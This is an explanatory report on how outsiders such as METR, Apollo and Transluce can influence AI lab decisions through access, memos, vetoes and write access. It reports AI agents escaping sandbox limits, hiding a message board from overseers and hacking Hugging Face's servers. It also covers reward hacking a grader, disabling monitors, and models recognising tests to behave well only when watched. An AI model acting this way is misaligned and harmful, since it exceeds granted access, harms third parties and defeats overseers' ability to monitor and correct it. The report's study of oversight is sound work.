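# Outside Influence over AI Lab Decisions: Vetoes, Memos, and Write Access to Code and Training Data

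## What AI labs decide, and how outsiders can take part

Frontier AI companies, or AI labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the largest. Like other companies, they make most decisions in private, within the law and under their boards' supervision. But their products also affect many people who aren't their customers. For example, a model that can find and exploit software flaws could be used against anyone who runs a server.

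Governments, researchers and some labs have therefore proposed ways for outsiders to take part. An outsider is a person or body that neither works for the company nor answers to its management, such as an evaluator, a regulator, an independent trustee or a member of the public. How much an outsider can do depends on the decision, because a lab makes many decisions between the first plan and the finished product, and different people in the company are responsible for them.

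### The decisions behind one model

Suppose a lab wants to train a model to write software and work through long tasks alone. The training run will occupy expensive chips for weeks or months, and someone, normally the chief executive or the head of research, has to approve it. That decision can be reopened at any time during the run. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (RL) on the latest models it meant to deploy, after some of its models had broken into another company's computers. In RL, a model tries tasks and the company adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. The company also drew up clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe monitoring alerts, the staff who respond should pause the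 activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An engineer on duty may therefore be able to stop a run, even where only an executive can approve starting one.

The lab also has to choose its training data and its RL environments. An RL environment consists of a task, the setting in which the model attempts it, and a grader, which is a program that scores the attempt. Research teams usually make these choices, and there are too many for a chief executive to review each one. RL strengthens whatever behavior scores well, so a grader that gives cheating a high score trains the model to cheat. OpenAI found that one agent, assigned to recreate a software package, had learned to exploit a flaw in the testing interface, copy the original package into its answer and collect a high reward. Researchers call this reward hacking.

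The lab's own staff start using the model before any customer sees it. Research and security leaders usually decide how far this internal deployment goes, often without anyone outside the lab knowing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such decision. During limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, the company saw failures that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, then built new tests and added monitoring.

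Before releasing a model, a lab decides when to release it, to which customers and with what safeguards. The chief executive usually makes the final decision after advice from product, safety and legal staff, but outsiders already have some influence over it. Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, reported that OpenAI changed its plans in discussions with the Trump administration before releasing its newest models to the general public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" but did not detail the changes, so it is hard to tell how far the government could have insisted on them.

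A lab must also decide what to tell governments about its models and the laws it wants. Policy staff and the chief executive are normally responsible for these statements. On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The same day, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent Altman a letter citing new evidence that OpenAI's agents had evaded safeguards on a larger scale than the company had disclosed.

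Finally, labs decide who works for them. A board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and managers hire and dismiss nearly everyone else. These decisions affect all the others, since somebody has to apply a safety rule. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, recalls that OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" unit in 2023, for research on keeping far more capable AI under control, and dissolved it within a year.

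### Six levels of influence

Suppose an outsider could find the flawed environment described earlier, in which an agent scored well by copying the original package.

At the lowest level, the outsider has read access, which is permission to look at code, data, models or records without changing them. An outsider with read access can open the grader, follow the agent's attempts and work out that the environment rewards cheating. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes from OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors, which provide for this kind of access to checkpoints (saved copies of a model at one point in its training), source code and training data, according to what each assessment needs. Read access doesn't oblige the company to act on what the outsider finds. It is still valuable, because an outsider who cannot see the environment will never know that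 there is anything to object to.

A memo is a written assessment or recommendation that does not bind the people making the decision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, wrote one about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the company's models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material from Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A lab can disregard such a finding, but doing so may be harder if the memo is public, because customers and legislators can read it too.

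Under a duty to respond, the company must either follow a recommendation or give written reasons for not following it. If our outsider recommends removing the environment, the research team still decides whether to remove it, but it can no longer ignore the memo. If the team keeps the environment and the model later cheats in the same way, a dated document will show the team's reasons for keeping it.

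The power to delay goes further. The outsider could, for example, keep the environment out of training for two weeks while somebody checks the grader. The company may then go ahead as planned. When a lab is racing its competitors, even a short wait sets it back, so an outsider who can impose one will probably win some concessions without using the power.

A veto is the power to stop a decision against the company's wishes, temporarily or permanently, so the power to delay a decision is a temporary veto. An outsider with a permanent veto could keep the environment out of training altogether but could not choose a replacement. Choosing one would require being the decision owner, the person or body whose approval settles the matter. An outsider who owned this decision would pick the environments and could add new ones that the company had never thought of.

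An outsider's level of influence may vary from one decision to the next. For example, a government might be able to block a release but only give an opinion on the training data. Outsiders can also have influence beyond their formal powers, as the "many changes" that OpenAI made in July suggest.

### Write access is a separate matter

These levels describe how much say an outsider has over a decision, whereas write access is permission to change code, data or training environments, or to submit changes that others must approve.

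Suppose the outsider may submit changes to the grader and rewrites it so that a copied package scores zero. An engineer at the lab reviews the new version and merges it into the shared code that the company runs. The next model trains on the corrected environment. The outsider has altered the model more directly than a memo could, but has no vote on when the lab releases it. The lab can also undo the change the following week, unless some rule prevents it.

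Conversely, a government agency with legal authority over releases could block one based on test results or the company's own risk report, without seeing any code. An account on the company's code system would not give the agency or an evaluator any more say over releases.

Vetoes and write access can overlap in the code system. Companies often name required reviewers, who must approve a proposed change before anyone can merge it. An outsider in that position would hold a veto over particular lines of code, perhaps without permission to write any. This power would be narrow, but not trivial if those lines were the graders for a large RL run.

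### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators worked with the labs on what Ough describes as a limited, precarious and often remote basis. They often tested the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise during internal deployment, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. And a model may recognise a test, which makes its good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in deeper access, but an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 supports its argument.

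In May and June, OpenAI began RL runs for several research models, including one it calls Internal Model 1, which it never meant to release. In many of the environments, the agents had no permission to reach the internet or one another. They did so anyway through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosts for installing software packages. They wrote files to it, using it as a message board, and got onto the internet through a flaw in it. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an Artifactory outage in early July did not know about the message board. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

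By July 8 the agents had a new board. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that came up on the board, 93% were among those 198. To look for answers, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using login credentials they had found exposed online and previously unknown software flaws. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and OpenAI announced its own part in the intrusion two days later.

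According to OpenAI, its own staff made the decisions that mattered, such as what the graders rewarded and when to resume the tests. They also ran the tests without the software that OpenAI uses elsewhere to monitor its models' written reasoning. The company later concluded that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A check before public release would not have helped, because Internal Model 1 had no public release. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, investigated the models' behaviour afterwards and published their own report in August, although Senator Blumenthal's office referred in its letter to reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

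Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already complained about the slowness of politics in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. On September 12, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, Amodei announced a step that needed no legislature. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that labs should slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet.

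The essay's plan has three steps: first embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company for weeks or longer, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators at once, without waiting for competitors, and called on governments to require the same of other labs. The evaluators would have ongoing, "employee-like" access to internal tools, documents and discussions, close to what relevant staff have. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that this meant the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Amodei also promised, in remarks quoted by Ough, that evaluators could publish their key findings without editorial control from Anthropic, including findings on the access they "received or didn't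 receive".

Amodei says evaluators should verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. The model for this role is the bank supervisor who works among a bank's employees. An evaluator could establish that Anthropic had broken one of its own commitments and tell the public, but the role as defined includes no right to hold up a training run, block a release, or even receive a written answer. Amodei comes closest to giving evaluators such a right in explaining pacing, which means that companies should take adequate time to make their models safe and that third-party evaluators should "confirm this". Evaluators would hold a veto if a lab had to wait for that confirmation before going on, but Amodei does not set that condition.

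Altman answered the same day in a post reproduced in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and added, "we will do the same". He, too, promised access but not authority, and since most employees cannot stop a release, employee-like access would not let evaluators stop one either.

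In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed its four agreements in November, but according to researchers in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the terms fall far short of Altman's promise. Access is only part of the difficulty. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little effect on actual decisions.

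The table below describes what an outsider at each of the six levels could do about each of the six decisions, whether or not any outsider can do it yet. Write access has no column because it can go with any level.

| Decision | Seeing | Memo | Owed a response | Delay | Veto | Owning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or continuing a training run | Reads plans, checkpoints and monitoring records | Advises stopping or going on | Gets written reasons if the run goes on | Holds the run for a fixed time | Stops the run | Orders a run or ends it |
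| Training data and RL environments | Reads data, tasks and graders | Lists flawed environments | Gets a fix or a reason for each one | Keeps an environment out until somebody checks it | Keeps an environment out for good | Chooses what the model trains on |
| Internal deployment | Reads usage logs and alerts | Advises limits on staff use | Gets reasons for wider use | Holds up staff access | Refuses staff access | Decides which staff may use the model, and for what |
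| Release timing and terms | Reads test results before launch | Advises on date and safeguards | Gets reasons for launching anyway | Moves the launch back | Blocks the launch | Sets the date and terms |
| Statements to governments | Reads drafts | Proposes corrections | Gets reasons for each rejected correction | Holds a statement back for checking | Blocks a statement in the company's name | Speaks for the company |
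| Hiring or dismissing key people | Learns who the candidates are | Gives an opinion on a candidate | Gets reasons for a different choice | Postpones an appointment or dismissal | Rejects an appointment or dismissal | Appoints and dismisses |

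## METR inside Anthropic: written findings without a vote

In the year before Anthropic announced its arrangement with evaluators on October 15, 2026, METR reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which present the company's case for how much danger its models pose. Starting in August, METR staff also worked at Anthropic on a larger study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR published the study on November 5. The reviews and the study show fairly well what an outsider can achieve with a lot of access but no vote.

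### What Anthropic agreed to

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six employees company equipment, space in its offices, and access to its internal tools. Anthropic had promised evaluators the same access as its own risk-assessment staff, so they should see roughly what the people who draft a Risk Report see. METR has read access and writes assessments, but Anthropic still decides what to train and release.

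Anthropic also explained that it shows evaluators some safety information it withholds from the public, either because the information could help malicious actors or because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and compute (the processing power that training uses). The company relies on evaluators to tell the public what this information means. It wants evaluators who know how tests of frontier models can go wrong, hold no equity in the company, and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

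Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that METR can publish its conclusions and that Anthropic has no veto over them. But Anthropic can redact information from a report before publication. EconoTimes described this right as covering certain sensitive findings, while METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material, under the approach to transparency it had published on October 14. Since nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, Anthropic could in principle remove almost all of the evidence and leave only the conclusion.

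METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell model use. METR says it runs on donations, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

It is harder to say how the arrangement could end. Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily and could presumably drop it, although the headline of Nolan's report called the access permanent. METR is presumably free to leave too. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company could replace one evaluator with another and still keep that pledge.

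Anthropic can narrow METR's work without ending it, and has already done so once. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the study, before METR reached a conclusion. Such a check matters for Amodei's proposal because a lab that says it is slowing down to work on safety should be able to show how it is using its compute.

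Besides METR, Anthropic's evaluators include SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats. The company is also in early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the summer's intrusion. On September 18 it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess their alignment. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each partner expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. It acknowledged that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report, or who should fund them. Unlike METR, Accenture has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies, because it also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI.

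### How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

The November study addressed the first fear in Amodei's September essay, that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If each model helps build the next, the time between models may shrink, leaving evaluators less time to examine each one. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, by how much, and whether AI was the reason.

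The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied records on headcount, staff use of AI, and the two main stages of training, which are pretraining (where a model learns from a large body of text and other data) and RL. Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of the speedup, and forecasts for a future model.

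Brinsa (2026) noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so it worked from documents, data and conversations. Most of this work took place before the October announcement, and the six evaluators may get further in their next study.

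METR measured progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the index to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The table gives its main estimates.

| Quantity | METR's estimate | How sure METR was |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace of improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | A figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
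| Growth in the index scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | 1.9 times | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8; other methods gave 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth in index scores when METR included every developer's models | 1.4 times | Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks than others |
| Share of the acceleration that came from AI | About 80% | A subjective guess with substantial uncertainty |

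A 1.9-fold acceleration means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. The confidence interval is narrower than METR's real uncertainty because it covers only the possible error in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and what to assume about the spread of difficulty among tasks. Other choices gave results ranging from almost no acceleration to nearly triple the old rate, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, the comparison overstates the later acceleration. Anthropic's models also now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure.

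Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that someone who looked only at public models could explain the recent scores as one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR could also plot models that Anthropic had never released, dating each by when most employees got access to it. With those models included, a lasting change in pace became the more plausible explanation.

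In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they were trying far more ideas now that AI could write the code. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The estimate is also compatible with the company as a whole being only twice as fast, since an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still wait days for chips and may produce no useful result.

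METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI accounted for most of the speedup by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers told METR of "signs of life". Most of the METR team accepted the overall estimate of about twice the old pace.

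### What the redactions took out

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions. METR also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could disclose the index results and what some researchers had said, but not the key intermediate measures it had examined, its estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more compute), or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

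METR based its headline estimate, that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, partly on private evidence, so readers have to trust that METR interpreted that evidence well. Outside statisticians can dispute the index results, because METR published the range and the assumptions behind it. But those results alone do not establish a doubling, since the range runs from 1.1 to 2.9 and its low end would mean that very little had changed. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to put it together. Review by other experts is most useful for evidence this ambiguous, but no other group could examine it. EconoTimes reported a related point from Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, who said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

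Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, such as a shortage of chips or good ideas, that might stop the company's research from accelerating further. Mowshowitz regretted the redaction, though he understood from the study that METR had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The loss is particularly important because legislators who want to know how much time they have to write a law can see METR's opinion but not the reasons for it.

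Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a post on X that Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. The defence is plausible on its face. If the study had included methods for faster research, publishing it could have sped up the race that Amodei wants to slow. But Anthropic benefits from the secrecy and also decides what to keep secret, and no neutral person reviews its choices.

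Still, METR's freedom to publish its conclusions was useful. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was not false, but it left out how close the company thought it was to a factor of 2. The public would probably never have known this without an outsider who had read both versions.

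The redactions also test Amodei's promise that evaluators could publish their key findings without editorial control. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted some of the "key findings" that most informed METR's conclusions. Anthropic kept the promise if "findings" means only final judgments, but not if it includes the facts behind them. The study began a month before the promise, perhaps on older terms, so the next one will be a fairer test.

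In late September Cotra (2026), a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. An auditor can check a company's accounts because companies keep them in a standard form and accountants agree on how to test them. AI companies make no standard claims about risk, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks the field can't develop such standards if everybody has to rely on opaque judgment. On this view, the redactions in November left readers unsure about one number and also deprived other researchers of material for working out better methods.

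### How a memo can change a decision

A memo can change a decision only if someone with the power to act reads it while the decision is still open. Anthropic's staff are METR's earliest readers, because the company must see a review before it can redact it, and they also supply the material and answer questions. In March 2026, for example, METR was reviewing Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work or otherwise act on its own in ways that could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic shared the unredacted text and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and METR gave its opinion on five of the redactions. An employee who has to answer such questions may notice a weakness in the argument before anyone publishes anything about it.

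These exchanges have changed Anthropic's reports. While METR was preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR and Anthropic each revised their documents several times in response to the other. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's report and published an account of how its two reviews differed.

The clearest case is the February 2026 Risk Report, which METR criticised for failing to support its conclusion about automated research. METR (2026) published two reviews of the report on May 8. The original review dealt with the text Anthropic first sent. The updated review took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version, though not necessarily in the same wording, and it reached the same verdict. METR promised another review if Anthropic made further changes that affected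 METR's opinion. It advised readers to use the original review, perhaps because readers who see only the corrected version can't tell what Anthropic believed before an outsider objected.

All of these changes were to documents. There is no public record of a METR review of a Risk Report leading Anthropic to stop a training run, alter an RL environment or postpone a release. A review may still have done so, since a company can act on criticism without crediting it, but outsiders would have no way to know.

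Part of the problem is that METR's findings can come late. METR published its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at the end of October 2025, after customers had been using both models for months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers models that Anthropic had on July 15, but it came out on November 5, sixteen weeks later. Anthropic's own staff presumably knew METR's opinion sooner, though not necessarily soon enough to act on it. METR did evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and published a summary on September 22. A team working in Anthropic's building could in principle object even earlier, while a training run is still under discussion. That may be the most valuable part of the October arrangement, but it is too early to know.

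A memo may also have more force if it appeals to the company's own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of commitments that links stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. In its review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. After reading the November study, Cotra went further and judged, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Claims like these are harder to dismiss than a general complaint because Anthropic wrote the thresholds. Anthropic also applies them, though, so METR can argue that the company has crossed a threshold but cannot make it act accordingly.

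Anthropic has not announced any duty to respond to METR in writing. McCandlish answered the November study on social media, and Anthropic evidently answered many of METR's questions during its reviews. These responses were voluntary, and the company could decline to respond when a finding is more embarrassing. A duty to respond would be a modest addition to the present terms. Anthropic could still make every decision it makes now, but it would have to explain, for example, why it disagreed that the July models had crossed the threshold. METR could then publish the answer or report that Anthropic had redacted it.

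Readers outside Anthropic can also apply pressure. According to Mowshowitz, many people shortened their forecasts for AI progress after the November study. He also urged Congress to take up the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion and subpoena Anthropic for the full text. METR cannot issue a subpoena, but it let Congress know what to request by disclosing that Anthropic had removed the most informative evidence.

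### The dispute over METR's independence

Four days after Amodei's September essay, and a month before Anthropic announced its terms, the writer SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. The essay is angry in places and accuses Amodei of bad faith for comparing METR with a bank regulator, but its arguments about independence, staff and authority deserve an answer.

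Gyges questions METR's independence, starting with METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client firm would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges suspects that METR would fail a similar test. The financial links are less direct. METR refuses cash from labs but accepts tokens, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. METR also grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI risk whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. More recently, METR received $10 million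 from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof.

Gyges doubts that METR has enough staff even to record what Anthropic is doing, let alone restrain it. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, whereas Anthropic has thousands of employees and millions of users.

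Gyges observes that a company can't opt out of oversight required by law, but Anthropic can send METR's staff home whenever it likes. METR knows this and may soften its criticism to keep its access. Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed a legal agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

Some of METR's later disclosures support Gyges. METR wrote in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the study team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. *The situation we are in* quotes a METR insider who called METR and similar organisations "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development, and who described a struggle to build benchmarks and run all the assessments that companies and governments ask for. Mowshowitz reported that METR has also agreed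 to assess OpenAI's largest RL run, so its staff must divide their attention.

METR's conduct is the best evidence for its independence. It has publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning in a Risk Report, disputed the company's position on a threshold, and disclosed that the company had removed its best evidence. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would have avoided all three. Donors pay METR's salaries, so losing access to Anthropic would deprive it of an important research subject but not its main income. METR's conflict-of-interest policy also commits it to disclose conflicts that it can't remove. In the case of the job offer, a colleague with no such conflict reviewed the team member's work. None of this would satisfy the rules for financial auditors, and friendship can influence judgment in ways that no disclosure reveals. Still, Gyges's claim that METR was never meaningfully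 independent fits poorly with what it has published.

The reply on staffing is weaker. The equivalent of two and a half people produced a useful study in eleven weeks, and an evaluator can learn a lot from a few well-chosen questions, but a small team can't watch everything. It has to take much of what the company tells it on trust, and a company that set out to mislead its evaluators might well succeed. Anthropic's answer is to add more evaluators, including Accenture, which is far larger than METR. That would ease the staff shortage, but more people with the same access would still depend on Anthropic to grant their requests.

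Gyges is largely right about authority. METR has in the past disclaimed the title of auditor and denied that it meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight. Anthropic says that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. These statements answer the charge that METR is posing as a regulator, but they also confirm that it isn't one. The main protection in the published terms is publicity. METR could not make Anthropic restore lost access, but Amodei promised that evaluators could report on access they had not received, so shutting METR out would do some damage to Anthropic's reputation. The extent of the damage would depend on whether customers, legislators and Anthropic's own employees cared.

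## OpenAI's four outside assessors: limited access during training

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company whose tools show what happens inside a model). OpenAI started with particular questions and decided what each assessor would need to answer them, whereas Anthropic gave METR's staff roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. The first assessments cover models during training and internal use, stages that Apollo had said outsiders usually see too late.

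OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on scope, on-site security, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The main terms for each assessor are as follows.

| Assessor | Question | Access | Length | First readers | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Four months | OpenAI | Two public reports, after redactions |
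| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest RL run? | Checkpoints, task attempts and monitoring records from that run | In phases, starting with that run | OpenAI | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | Do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI and a board committee | One report, on released models only, after redactions |
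| Goodfire | What is happening inside a model during training, and what needs fixing? | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | A continuing collaboration | OpenAI's researchers | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

### METR and Transluce

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR can set its own priorities within it and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would examine how well OpenAI monitors its models.

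These terms are better than the ones METR had five months earlier. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. METR worked remotely and had access to the final checkpoint and a variant it called "railfree". OpenAI told NPR that assessors can now publish once the company has redacted confidential information. Redaction gives OpenAI less control than approval of the whole text, although a broad definition of "confidential" would narrow the difference.

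Transluce is mainly testing the internal evaluations that OpenAI uses to find out whether a model deceives people or cheats at its tasks. A good score means little if the evaluation misses those behaviours. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and can run some of their own evaluations on the available models. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

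Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and office space. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable, but they give the company some say over who examines it.

A more serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about at least one model it will have access to, which OpenAI keeps for itself. Internal Model 1, whose agents took part in the summer's break-ins, was also a model of this kind. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model during the pilot, the public report couldn't include it. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee would still learn of it, because Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings.

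### Apollo's four claims

Apollo is sending six people. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. They have four claims to test:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion.
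3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

Apollo plans one report on the first claim and another on the remaining three. In each, Apollo will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess.

The first claim is the hardest to check from outside. Suppose an RL environment includes a monitor that ends the attempt whenever the agent breaks a rule. An agent that disables the monitor can break rules, finish the task and score well, so training makes it more likely to disable monitors. If the finished model then passes every test, later training may have removed the habit, or the model may have learned to recognise tests and behave well only when it detects one. An evaluator would struggle to tell which happened from the finished model alone, but would have a better chance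 if they could also compare checkpoints, read the training attempts and inspect the grader.

For this reason Apollo Research has argued that outside assessments of training runs should become a standard part of AI safety. Assessors would examine RL environments, reward signals, intermediate checkpoints and the developer's response to warning signs. One reason for concern is that Apollo and OpenAI had earlier found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders as RL progresses.

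The fourth claim is also uncertain because it depends on models writing down their real reasoning in a form that a monitor can follow. According to a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had been investigating why this had become harder with the company's Astra-class models.

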